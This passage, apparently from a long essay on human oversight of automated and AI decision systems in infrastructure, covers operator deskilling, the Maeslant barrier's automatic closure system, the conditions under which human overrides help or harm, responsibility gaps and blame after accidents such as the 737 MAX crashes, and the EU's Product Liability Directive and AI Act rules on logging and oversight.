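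Stephen Casner and colleagues found some direct evidence of this loss of skill in 2014, when they tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with various levels of automation switched off. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control had held up fairly well. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Control-room operators mostly need these mental skills, so the result is more worrying for industry than a loss of dexterity would be.

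A 2025 study from Polish hospitals suggests that the decline can be quick. After doctors started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies, they found at least one growth in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4%. The researchers compared the three months before the hospitals introduced AI with the three months after. Patients and workload may have differed between these periods, so the AI may not have caused the whole drop.

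Simulator training is the obvious remedy, and it works only if it exercises the skills that operators are losing. In Fallon (2026), in *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC*, researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory describe training for grid operators from four American utilities. A trainer paused the simulation to ask what had changed, what it meant and what would happen next. The answers did not capture everything the operators were thinking, because they were already planning their response. The laboratory's new 12-hour course in critical thinking therefore also records which displays an operator opens after an event, and compares them with the best sequence:

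$$\text{content accuracy} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}, \qquad \text{order accuracy} = \frac{L}{K}$$

$TP$ is the number of useful steps the operator took, $FP$ the number of unnecessary ones and $FN$ the number of useful ones they missed. $K$ is the number of steps the two sequences share, and $L$ is how many of those the operator took in the right order. An operator who opened four of five useful displays and two unnecessary ones would score 4/7, or 57%, for content. If three of the four were in the right order, the order score would be 75%. An owner could repeat the test every year to see whether scores fall after a new AI tool arrives. An experienced operator who reaches the right answer by a different route may also score low, so a trainer still has to look at the outcome.

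### Running by hand when the computers stop

Overriding a system helps only if people can then do its work. In December 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and restored power by hand within hours. Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* that workers still had to operate some of the breakers manually more than two months after the attack. The companies coped because their equipment had manual controls and their staff knew how to use them.

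Concern about such attacks has grown with AI. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026 by the OT Cyber Coalition, an American industry group, argues that US policy on AI security should make the ability to keep operating through a disruption a central aim. The paper drew on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants.

The *2025 State of ICS/OT Security Survey* (2025) by SANS, a security training organisation, found that 22% of organisations had a cybersecurity incident in their industrial systems within a year. About 40% of the incidents disrupted operations, and nearly 20% of the incidents took more than a month to fix. A plant may run normally for part of that month, so these figures don't show how long people had to work by hand or how long they could have done so.

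An owner can estimate how long its staff could run a site by hand. Suppose a compressor station normally needs one person per shift, but four when people read the gauges and move the valves themselves. Running three shifts a day by hand then takes 12 person-shifts. Ten qualified people who each work five shifts a week provide 50, enough for about four days. A month-long recovery would exhaust them well before it ended unless the owner could shut the station down or borrow staff. This estimate is optimistic until the ten people have run the station by hand for a full shift.

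### The Maeslant barrier closes itself

The Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam is a rare case in which a public authority openly chose to let a computer make a major safety decision. Its two floating gates, each 210 metres wide, rest in docks on either side of a busy shipping channel. During a storm surge they float out, fill with water and sink to the bottom, protecting about two million people. A computer system called BOS decides when to close the gates. It acts without anyone's approval, so it is closed-loop control, although its Dutch name means "decision and support system".

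*Lessons from the Application of Formal Methods* (Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans, 1999) explains the choice. Chaudron and Wijbrans worked for the company that built BOS. A failure analysis assumed that people fail about once in 1,000 times at complex tasks such as deciding when to close the barrier and then closing it. The designers wanted BOS to fail to close the barrier less than once in 10,000 times. They set a stricter limit of one in 100,000 for failing to reopen it, because river water trapped behind the gates could destroy the whole barrier.

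The figure for people is a general estimate that did not come from tests at the barrier, and if anything it is generous. HEART, a method safety engineers use to estimate human error, starts from a failure rate of 16% for complex tasks that need a high level of understanding and skill. Checks by colleagues would reduce this rate, but a storm at night might increase it.

The case for the computer was also stronger under the original standard than it is now. De Deugd (2006) reports in *Achterlandstudie Maeslantkering* that the barrier was supposed to close in 99.9% of cases, and that an assessment found it didn't. A person who failed once in 1,000 times would have used up that allowance, leaving none for equipment faults such as a broken pump. Adviescollege ICT-toetsing (2023), which reviews the Dutch government's IT projects, gives the current legal limit as one failure in 100 closures. A human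 decision-maker would use a tenth of that allowance, and BOS would use a hundredth if it meets its target. The difference still matters, but most of the remaining risk must come from elsewhere.

The decision rules are short. According to CGI, the company that maintains the system, BOS calculates the expected water levels at Rotterdam and Dordrecht every ten minutes from weather and water measurements. H2O's *Eerste daadwerkelijke sluiting Maeslantkering goed verlopen* (2007) reports that BOS calls in the operational team if it predicts 2.60 metres above the Dutch reference level at Rotterdam, and starts the closure if it predicts more than 3 metres. A predicted level above 2.90 metres at Dordrecht also triggers a closure, according to *Maeslant Barrier* by Rijkswaterstaat, the public agency that owns the barrier. To close the barrier, BOS sends one command at a time to a separate control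 system, BesW, which runs the pumps and motors and reports when each step is complete.

People set the rule aside at the barrier's first storm closure, in November 2007. Rijkswaterstaat's *Verslag van de stormvloed van 9 november 2007* (2007) records that the barrier's manager had temporarily lowered the closing level. The gates began to move at 23:06 on 8 November, and the barrier was fully open again at 21:35 the next day. A computer carried out the closure, as H2O reported, but a person had chosen the level at which it would act.

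*Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw* (Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman) classifies all the barrier's closures before December 2023 as either tests or interventions by the manager, including one in January 2018, when all the country's surge barriers closed for the first time. The barrier first closed automatically at its normal level on 21 December 2023, 26 years after it opened.

*Stormvloedrapport SR101* (Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues, 2024) gives the timetable for that day. BOS paged the operational team at about 01:00, and everyone was in place two hours later. The port received an advance warning at 12:10 and a request to stop shipping at 16:30, and the signals turned red at 18:30. The gates left their docks at 20:10, exactly when BOS had first predicted, and reached the bottom at about 21:30. By 02:00 the river stood higher than the sea. The gates were afloat again by 04:00, and ships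 could pass at about 05:00.

The team had to watch the closure and intervene if BOS failed or seemed about to make a wrong decision, but it never needed to. It had 19 hours between the first alert and the closure, far more time than most operators who supervise automation have. But a wrong decision would have been difficult to notice. The national water centre forecast a level of 3.00 metres at Rotterdam with the barrier open, right at the closing level, and its standards allow forecast errors of up to 65 centimetres. A supervisor who disagreed with BOS that morning would have had little evidence that their own judgement was better.

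People matter more when the machinery fails. A notice in TED (2023), the EU's journal of public contracts, states that the operational team is important for meeting the legal failure limit. When an upgrade of the control system fell behind schedule, the agency added team members to compensate. *Maeslant Barrier* (Walraven, 2019), a presentation by an engineer at the agency, describes a failure analysis that covers about 9,000 basic events and includes both human errors and people's ability to correct faults. One slide shows a mistake that is hard to model, in which somebody had tightened all the bolts too much.

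How well the team would perform is less certain. *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact*, a master's thesis (Waasdorp, 2025), lists the unverified reliability of human interventions as one of three gaps in the official risk analysis. If the gaps were filled, the estimated chance that the barrier fails to close could rise tenfold or fall by up to half. The thesis relies partly on expert judgement, so this range is a better guide to the uncertainty in the official figure than to the true chance of failure.

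The barrier is also a clear example of Bainbridge's problem. Van den Brink and de Goederen estimated in *Recurrence intervals for the closure of the Dutch Maeslant surge barrier* that it would close about once in ten years, so a team member could see only a few real closures in a whole career. Walraven notes that people can often gain the necessary expertise only through operational work. Rijkswaterstaat uses training, exams and test closures to make up for the lack of real ones, and Bakker and colleagues have built a prototype simulator that replays past closures. Its users were mostly enthusiastic, but the technicians who do the practical work had reservations. In *Human factors in system reliability*, Vrancken, Van den Berg and Dos Santos Soares (2008) conclude more generally that people cannot be excluded from operating such a system or from its decisions.

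### What carries over to learned models

BOS runs on written rules and a physical forecast of the water level, and was not trained on examples. Anyone can check whether a forecast of 3.10 metres should have led to a closure. The written rules also allow engineers to analyse the software mathematically. The builders wrote 20,000 lines of formal specification, although Chaudron and colleagues admit that they did not fully prove a single line of the program correct. Beers (2025) has since investigated how far such methods can verify BesW. A neural network that estimates a compressor's risk has no comparable rules for an engineer to check. The argument for trusting the barrier's computer over a person therefore doesn't apply to a learned model, which would need its own evidence.

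The arrangements around BOS transfer much better. The system calls in its team hours before it acts, a manager can change the threshold, trained people can take over, and the owner includes their performance in the safety calculation. The compressor's owner could copy all four. For example, the model could alert the maintenance engineer at 5%, well before the 8% or 10% at which somebody has to decide, just as BOS calls its team at 2.60 metres.

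### Control without approving each step

The barrier suggests that people can control a system without approving its actions. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed this idea in 2018 in an account of "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. Their first condition, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Their second, tracing, requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

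The barrier does fairly well on both. It closes when people would be in danger, stays open when closing would only obstruct ships, and reopens before the river becomes the greater threat. The manager who lowered the level in 2007 presumably understood how BOS would respond to the new level.

The compressor can fail the tracking condition even if the operator approves every stop. If the owner leaves deaths out of the cost figures, the system gives the same advice however many people live next to the station. The operator is in the loop, but the system doesn't respond to one of the strongest reasons for stopping. A loose vibration sensor causes a different tracking failure, because the estimate then reflects the condition of the sensor instead of the machine.

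Critics can fairly ask whose reasons count, because the word "relevant" doesn't settle the conflict between an owner who wants to avoid a needless stop and neighbours who want to be safe. The account is more useful for finding missing reasons than for ranking them. Tracing is also harder for a learned model, because nobody can follow all its internal calculations. A safety manager who knows the test results, the limits of the training data and the conditions in which the model fails could still meet a reasonable version of the condition, but having only signed the purchase order would not be enough.

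### When overriding makes things worse

The most serious objection to human oversight is that people also override systems that are right. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, emergency cooling started automatically after a valve stuck open. The operators mistakenly thought the reactor held too much water and cut the flow, and part of the core melted.

A simple calculation shows when overrides help. Let $p$ be the chance that the system makes a wrong decision, $c$ the share of wrong decisions that people correct, and $w$ the share of right decisions that they spoil. The chance of a wrong outcome with oversight is

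$$p(1-c) + (1-p)\,w$$

which is lower than $p$ only if $p\,c > (1-p)\,w$. Suppose the compressor's advice is wrong 10% of the time and the operator catches half of the errors. Oversight then reduces mistakes as long as the operator spoils fewer than about one in 18 right decisions. If BOS is wrong once in 10,000 times and the team catches 90% of its errors, the team may spoil no more than about one right decision in 11,000. A team that spoiled one in 1,000 would make a wrong outcome about ten times as likely as the computer alone would. The better the automation, the more harm a given rate of mistaken overrides does.

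The formula treats all mistakes as equally costly, but they seldom are. Stopping the compressor needlessly costs a tenth as much as letting it fail, so an owner can accept many needless stops for each failure they prevent. This suggests letting one operator stop the machine at any time, but requiring a second person's agreement to keep it running after the safety system signals a stop. At Three Mile Island, a similar rule would have made it harder for operators to reduce the emergency cooling.

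This doesn't work where no state is reliably safe. Closing the barrier protects Rotterdam from the sea, but keeping it closed too long can flood the city from the river, and disconnecting a power line may overload another. An owner can then restrict overrides to failures that are easy to recognise, such as a computer that has stopped responding or a gate that hasn't moved. People are unlikely to overrule a correct decision in these cases, because the system has visibly stopped carrying out decisions.

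Supporters of oversight also point out that accident reports record harmful overrides far more often than useful ones, because nobody investigates when an operator corrects a bad setpoint and nothing goes wrong. The compressor's owner could estimate how often overrides help and how often they do harm by logging every override and having an engineer review it later. The engineer would also need to review a sample of cases in which the operator accepted the advice, since the override log would not include errors that operators missed. After a planned stop, an inspection of the bearing would often show whether the operator had been right to intervene.

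## Who is answerable when an advised decision causes harm

Suppose the model estimates a 9% chance that the compressor will fail, the owner's rule is to stop it at 10%, and the operator lets it run. Thirty hours later a seal fails, and escaping gas ignites and burns a neighbour. The operator followed the owner's rule, and the model's estimate may well have been accurate.

Responsibility for the burns can mean four things. Causal responsibility means contributing to the harm, as the worn seal, the threshold and the operator's decision all did. Moral responsibility here means deserving blame. Professional responsibility concerns the duties of a job, which an operator who follows an approved procedure has usually met. Legal responsibility determines who has to pay or face a penalty, and someone who did nothing wrong can still have to pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing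 and Moral Responsibility* explains that even causal responsibility is hard to establish when tasks are spread over many people and machines, because it is difficult to connect any one person's act with the result.

### Whether learning machines leave nobody to blame

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody meets the usual conditions of blame. A person deserves blame only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from the manual what it will do, so the operator is responsible for harm when the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't.

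Learning upsets this arrangement because the machine's behaviour comes partly from data it receives after it leaves the factory. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that keeps adjusting to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. Neither the manufacturer nor the people running the building could have predicted this. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to deserve blame. He also thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic, so the gap in responsibility will grow.

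Matthias is right that blame requires control and foresight, but it requires less foresight than he assumes. A driver who speeds past a school deserves blame even though he can't predict which child will step into the road, because that kind of harm is foreseeable. In a footnote, Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that any particular lift will. But people who take risks with others' safety rarely have a guarantee. Whoever sets the compressor's threshold at a 10% chance of failure knows that, if the estimates are accurate, nearly one in ten machines with an estimate just below it will fail. They could deserve blame for accepting that risk without a good reason.

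The premise that nobody controls a learned output is most convincing for systems that keep learning in use, like the lifts. A supplier that fixes the compressor's model before installation can test the exact version the operator will see. The owner decides where to use the model and what protects people when it is wrong. Matthias's claim that society can't do without learning machines may be true for exploring planets, but compressors ran with fixed alarms for decades, so an owner who installs a learned model does so by choice. The premise is still somewhat convincing when dozens of people each controlled a small part of the system and none of them did anything seriously wrong.

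If everyone was careful and the one-in-eleven outcome happened anyway, those who deny the gap can call it an ordinary accident. Matthias himself describes a technician who steers a remote vehicle into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm, where nobody is at fault and society absorbs the loss. The philosopher Daniel Tigard, who denied in 2021 that technology creates such a gap, treats responsibility as a flexible set of practices that can adapt to new machines. The deniers seem right that blameless harm is nothing new. But the owner profits from running the compressor while the neighbour bears part of the risk, so the absence of blame can't settle who pays for the burns.

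Some philosophers divide the problem into four gaps. In a culpability gap, the kind Matthias described, nobody deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, nobody can explain their part in the harm to the people it affected, and in a public accountability gap, officials can't explain theirs to the public. An active responsibility gap arises before the harm, when people don't know or don't care that preventing it is their job. The division is useful because the remedies differ. A readable model might help the owner explain the decision to the neighbour, but it wouldn't make anyone more culpable. The owner could close the active responsibility gap without new technology by assigning an engineer to compare the model's estimates with actual failures every quarter.

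### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. As the nearest human, the operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

The operators at Three Mile Island cut the emergency cooling, but Elish points out that the control room had no direct reading of the cooling-water level and that managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission found systemic problems but still wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

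Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people, after ice blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the crew stalled the aircraft. Airbus had started replacing that type of sensor but hadn't yet reached this aircraft. Under the rules for certifying autopilots, an autopilot that gave the pilot the specified time to take over had worked correctly, so only the pilot could have failed.

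Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the overdose, and investigators had spent months on the cases before the public heard of them. Crumple zones therefore seem most likely right after a highly publicised accident.

The concept doesn't establish how much blame an operator deserves, and in the first two accidents the operators did make serious mistakes. Elish chose a few famous cases and looked mainly at American news coverage, so her study shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is. In one of her cases, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's standard automatic braking was switched off whenever Uber's own software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver, who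 had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, after Elish's study was published.

### How blame moved after the 737 MAX crashes

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The flight-control software involved, MCAS, used fixed rules written by engineers rather than a learned model. The case is still relevant because official investigators documented who had known what.

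MCAS activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps up. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, the software moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down, for up to about nine seconds. Pilots could counter this with a switch, but the software could start again five seconds after they released it. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time.

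On the Lion Air flight in Indonesia, the angle-of-attack sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees, and the MCAS software pushed the nose down more than 20 times. Indonesia's accident investigators reported in 2019 that neither the flight manuals nor the training had told pilots about MCAS. Boeing had assumed that a crew would recognise and correct an unwanted activation within about four seconds. A US House committee found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. The committee also found that Boeing had a commercial reason to keep MCAS out of the training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator sessions.

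After the first crash, Boeing sent pilots a bulletin telling them to follow an existing procedure, which was to switch off the electric trim and turn a wheel by hand. Four months later, the Ethiopian Airlines crew switched off the electric trim, but the aircraft was already flying too fast for them to turn the wheel. They apparently switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. In April 2019, Boeing's chief executive said the pilots had not "completely" followed the procedures.

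The House committee's report instead blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions, its concealment of information and weak oversight by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than 2.5 billion dollars to settle a charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a Boeing technical pilot whose lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Some disagreement about the crews' role remains. Ethiopia's final report attributed the second crash to MCAS. American accident investigators agreed, but wanted the crew's handling of thrust and trim included among the causes.

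Elish's pattern fits the first months better than the final outcome. Blame reached the manufacturer because the flight recorders had stored the trim commands and investigators could obtain Boeing's internal documents. A second crash within five months also made it harder to treat the first as one crew's mistake. An industrial site may have no equivalent of the flight recorder, and an inquiry would then have to weigh the operator's memory against the supplier's account.

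### When an explanation only makes the operator easier to blame

Boeing's bulletin gave the Ethiopian crew knowledge that the Lion Air crew had lacked. It made them somewhat more able to act, since they knew which switches to use, and much easier to blame, since critics could say they had been told what to do. But reading about the procedure was very different from practising it in a simulator at high speed.

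An explanation on the compressor's screen can have the same effect. Blame requires both knowledge and choice. A chart adds to the operator's knowledge, but an operator with no time to check the sensor and no authority to stop the machine below 10% has the same choices as before. At the inquiry, a lawyer could point out that the screen showed 4.5 percentage points attributed to vibration and ask why the operator did nothing.

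When designing the screen, the owner can check whether each item belongs there by writing next to it the action it allows the operator to take. "Vibration contributes most" might allow the operator to call a technician or compare the reading with a second sensor. An item with no action next to it is better kept in the log, where the maintenance engineer and the investigator can find it and the operator can open it on request. The log can also protect the operator, for example by proving that the screen never showed a fault that the supplier later calls obvious.

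### What each person knew before the compressor failed

| Person | Knew | Didn't know | Has to answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Test results, the training data, which sensors the model lacks | The machine's condition that night | Whether estimates of 9% match real failure rates, and whether it told the owner about known limits |
| Owner | The costs, the houses near the station | How the model calculates its estimate | Choosing the model, and a failure cost that leaves out deaths |
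| Engineer who set the threshold | That 10% depends on the owner's cost figure | Which estimates would precede a failure | Choosing 10%, and recording the reasons |
| Operator | The 9% estimate, the explanation, the 10% rule | How the engineer had calculated the threshold | Following the procedure, and making the checks there was time for |

With a possible death valued at 10 million euros, the threshold would have been 8% and the procedure would have required a stop. The decision therefore depended on a choice made months earlier. If the engineer proposed 8% and the owner insisted on 10%, most of the blame belongs to the owner. The operator deserves little or no blame.

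Different facts would change who is to blame. If a technician had phoned to report a grinding noise and the operator had ignored it, the operator would share the blame. If the supplier's tests had shown that machines rated at 9% failed 20% of the time, and the supplier had not disclosed this, the supplier would deserve most of the blame. If the estimate had been an accurate 7% under a properly approved threshold of 8%, perhaps nobody would be to blame.

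Knowing that the compressor failed makes the decision to run it look worse than it was. To correct for this, the investigator could give the evening's record to ten operators from other stations without telling them what happened next. If nine would also have let the compressor run, it would be hard to argue that this operator fell below the professional standard.

### What the investigator needs from the log

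That exercise is possible only if the owner has kept a record of what the operator saw. Apart from the logging that the EU AI Act requires, the investigator of an advised decision would need at least the following:

- **Inputs:** the raw sensor readings with their times, and any sign that a sensor was faulty.
- **Model version:** a stored copy of the exact model, with the threshold in force and the name of the person who approved it.
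- **Output:** the 9% estimate and the time at which it appeared on the screen.
- **Explanation shown:** the chart or text as the operator saw it. A retrained model may give a different chart for the same readings.
- **Action taken:** what the operator did, including a decision to do nothing, with any reason given at the time and the other alarms that were active.

The investigator can then run the stored model on the stored readings. If the result is 9% again, the screen showed what the model calculated. If it is 11%, something changed the number before it was displayed, and the operator never received the advice to stop. Because the log also records how a person works, it needs the same restrictions as other data about workers.

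### What the new Product Liability Directive changes

The neighbour can receive compensation even if no one is to blame. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. A model the supplier sold before then normally stays under the 1985 rules, even if the compressor fails years later.

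The neighbour could claim for the burns and for damage to their home. The owner couldn't use the directive to recover its 2 million euros, because the directive allows only natural persons to claim and excludes property used solely for professional purposes. It would have to rely on its contract with the supplier. The owner could also become a defendant, since the directive treats a company as a manufacturer if it develops a product for its own use or substantially modifies one outside the original manufacturer's control. Retraining the model might count as a substantial modification, but changing a threshold that the supplier left for the owner to set probably wouldn't.

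The neighbour still has to prove that the model was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. For a product meant to prevent damage, a court also considers whether it failed to do so. But a single failure doesn't prove that the 9% estimate was wrong. The best evidence is in the supplier's records. If its customers kept their machines running after 200 estimates of 9%, about 18 machines should have failed. Forty failures would mean the model seriously underestimated the risk.

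Under the disclosure rules, a neighbour who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the evidence in an understandable form. If the supplier doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm.

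A model's opacity can help a claimant, but it isn't enough on its own to win the case. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link, even after disclosure, the court must presume the defect, the link or both, provided the claimant shows that whatever is presumed is at least likely. The supplier can rebut the presumption, but this will be harder if it can't explain its own model.

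Causation is a particular problem for decision support because a person decides how to act on the output before the harm occurs. If a sound model would have estimated 12%, the log can be used to prove that the procedure would have required a stop, but if it would have estimated 9.5%, the machine would have run anyway. The directive also states that a third party's act or omission doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability, so a supplier whose defective model contributed to the harm can't reduce the neighbour's compensation by blaming the operator. If the operator is the injured person, however, a court may reduce the compensation because of the operator's own fault, which would give the supplier a financial reason to blame them.

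A supplier can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. Countries may restrict this defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden also propose a less demanding test than "excessive" difficulty, which may conflict with the directive's aim of uniform rules.

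The directive takes effect through national laws, due by 9 December 2026, and many countries are late. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known public progress. Germany published its law on 27 October. Ireland had still not published a draft on 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although the responsible department had said it would meet the deadline. Eversheds Sutherland expected numerous countries to struggle (*Same Rules; Different Routes*, 2026). Until national law contains the directive's rules, claimants generally can't enforce them directly against a private company.

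The German law goes further on evidence because courts can also order disclosure from third parties, as A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains. A neighbour who sued the supplier could therefore obtain the owner's control-room log. Third parties may refuse to reveal trade secrets, and their withholding evidence doesn't create a presumption against the defendant. A court-appointed expert can examine source code or training data without the other side seeing it, at least at first. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) reports on a parliamentary hearing in April, where the chamber of industry and commerce wanted stronger protection for trade secrets and the consumer federation wanted a right to evidence before a lawsuit starts.

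The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. The withdrawal makes little difference in the compressor example, because the proposal's preamble excluded cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a person then decided, on the grounds that the harm could be traced to that person in the usual way. Claims would therefore have been directed towards the operator or their employer, much as Elish warned.

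National law may offer the neighbour an easier claim, and the directive leaves that claim intact. Germany, for example, makes the owner of a gas pipeline liable for injuries from escaping gas without proof of fault, so a neighbour there would probably sue the owner, who could then seek to recover the money from the supplier.

Under the directive, an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the liable company. The right to sue normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new period for the modified product. The owner should therefore keep the log for at least ten years after the last major change to the model. The three sensors produce 4,320 readings a day, which at eight bytes each take up only about 126 megabytes over ten years.

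## What laws and regulators require

Liability rules apply once someone has been hurt. The EU AI Act also imposes duties beforehand, including logging and human oversight, but the strictest apply only to high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's current reading, a model that predicts gas pipeline failures generally isn't high-risk.

### Which infrastructure systems are high-risk

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Point 2 covers AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, managing road traffic, or supplying water, gas, heat or electricity. Under Article 6(1), AI is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product regulated by EU product-safety law, or is itself such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. Industrial examples of such products include pressure equipment and equipment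 for explosive atmospheres.

Most cases depend on the meaning of "safety component". Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte points out in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that the second condition covers systems that seem unrelated to safety. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a program that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Such a program is a safety component if a fault in it could produce carbon monoxide.

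The list in point 2 is narrower than the phrase "critical infrastructure" suggests. It does not include chemical plants, so a European copy of the AI-controlled column at ENEOS Materials would not fall under Annex III, although product-safety law might still apply. The European Commission also excludes oil pipelines, hydrogen and the nuclear parts of nuclear power stations, but includes natural gas treatment. The Act covers only AI systems, which infer from their inputs how to produce an output, so a PID controller and the written rules of the Maeslant barrier probably fall outside it, however serious their failure would be.

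### What the Act demands of a high-risk system

Under the Act, the supplier is the "provider" and the company that uses the system is the "deployer", which in the compressor example is the owner. Four articles set out most of their duties to the people in the control room.

| Article | Who must act | Main duty | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Supplier | Make the system able to log events automatically throughout its life | Which readings, outputs and explanations the log contains |
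| 13 | Supplier | Make the system transparent enough for the owner to interpret and use its output, and state its accuracy, limits and known risks | Whether the system explains individual outputs |
| 14 | Supplier | Enable people to monitor the system, interpret its output, disregard it and stop the system | How much time they have |
| 26 | Owner | Appoint competent, trained people with authority to oversee it, keep the logs, and suspend use and report if a risk appears | How to test whether the oversight works |

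Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets out the purposes of logs, such as identifying risks and monitoring operation, but lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. An infrastructure supplier would probably have to log inputs and outputs, but could argue that it doesn't need to log the chart on the operator's screen. Article 26 requires the owner to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. An injured neighbour has three years to sue under the Product Liability Directive, so an owner who deleted logs after six months could lose the best evidence before the claim arrived.

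Article 13 does not require an explanation for each output. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". If the compressor's model were high-risk, the supplier might comply without any attribution chart. It could instead state facts that would help an operator more than an unfaithful chart: that about 18 of 200 machines with an estimate of 9% later failed, that the model has no sensor on the oil supply, and that tonight's 9% would fall to 6% if one thermometer stuck at its normal reading.

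A bare percentage would be harder to defend because, under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people overseeing the system should be able to interpret its output correctly. Someone who sees only "9%" can't tell a failing bearing from a faulty sensor. The Act sets no time limit or pass mark for interpreting output, so an owner who wants 18 out of 20 operators to identify the sensor within two minutes has to write that into the purchase contract.

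The two articles on oversight cover most of the five conditions for catching an error. Article 14 covers noticing and understanding problems, including the danger of automation bias, and Article 26 adds authority. Neither explicitly mentions time, but Article 14 requires oversight to be "effective", which it could hardly be if it came too late. Article 14 also calls for a stop button or a similar way to halt the system in a safe state. That suits the compressor better than a power grid or a storm barrier, where stopping may be dangerous too.

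The supplier's technical file, which the operator never sees, must record what the system is designed to optimise for and the main design choices. This requirement comes closer than any other in the Act to addressing the value judgements behind a threshold. An authority that read the file could ask why a failure cost of 2 million euros included nothing for a death. However, the supplier of an infrastructure system assesses its own compliance. Of the systems covered by Annex III, only biometric ones can currently require an outside assessor.

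### The missing right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system from Annex III significantly affects them. They can ask the deployer what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article expressly excludes the critical infrastructure systems in point 2 of the annex.

Article 27 requires public bodies and some private companies to assess how certain high-risk systems could affect people's fundamental rights, but it exempts infrastructure systems. Suppliers register infrastructure systems with national authorities instead of in the EU-wide database. The 2026 amendments did not change these rules or the wording of Articles 12 to 14 and 26.

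There are sensible reasons for the exclusion. Most infrastructure decisions are not about individuals, and a grid operator couldn't explain every switching action to a million customers. Detailed explanations could also help an attacker find weak points.

These reasons are less convincing for load shedding. In the three-feeder example, the cheapest plan always cut feeder C because the analyst had assigned a low cost to outages there. Even if the planning software were classified as high-risk, a household without heating could not use Article 86 to find out about that figure. The company could explain its rule for choosing districts without revealing details of any particular switch.

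AI that allocates work according to a person's behaviour or evaluates their performance is high-risk under a separate point of Annex III, and the right to an explanation in Article 86 covers it. An operator who got fewer shifts because of such a program could therefore ask why, but Article 86 would not let a neighbour with burns ask why the compressor had kept running. The Act also bans emotion recognition at work, with limited exceptions. The European Commission treats fatigue as a physical state, so a camera that only detects drowsiness isn't covered by the ban, though software that used the camera's results to assign shifts could still be high-risk.

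### The Commission's narrow reading

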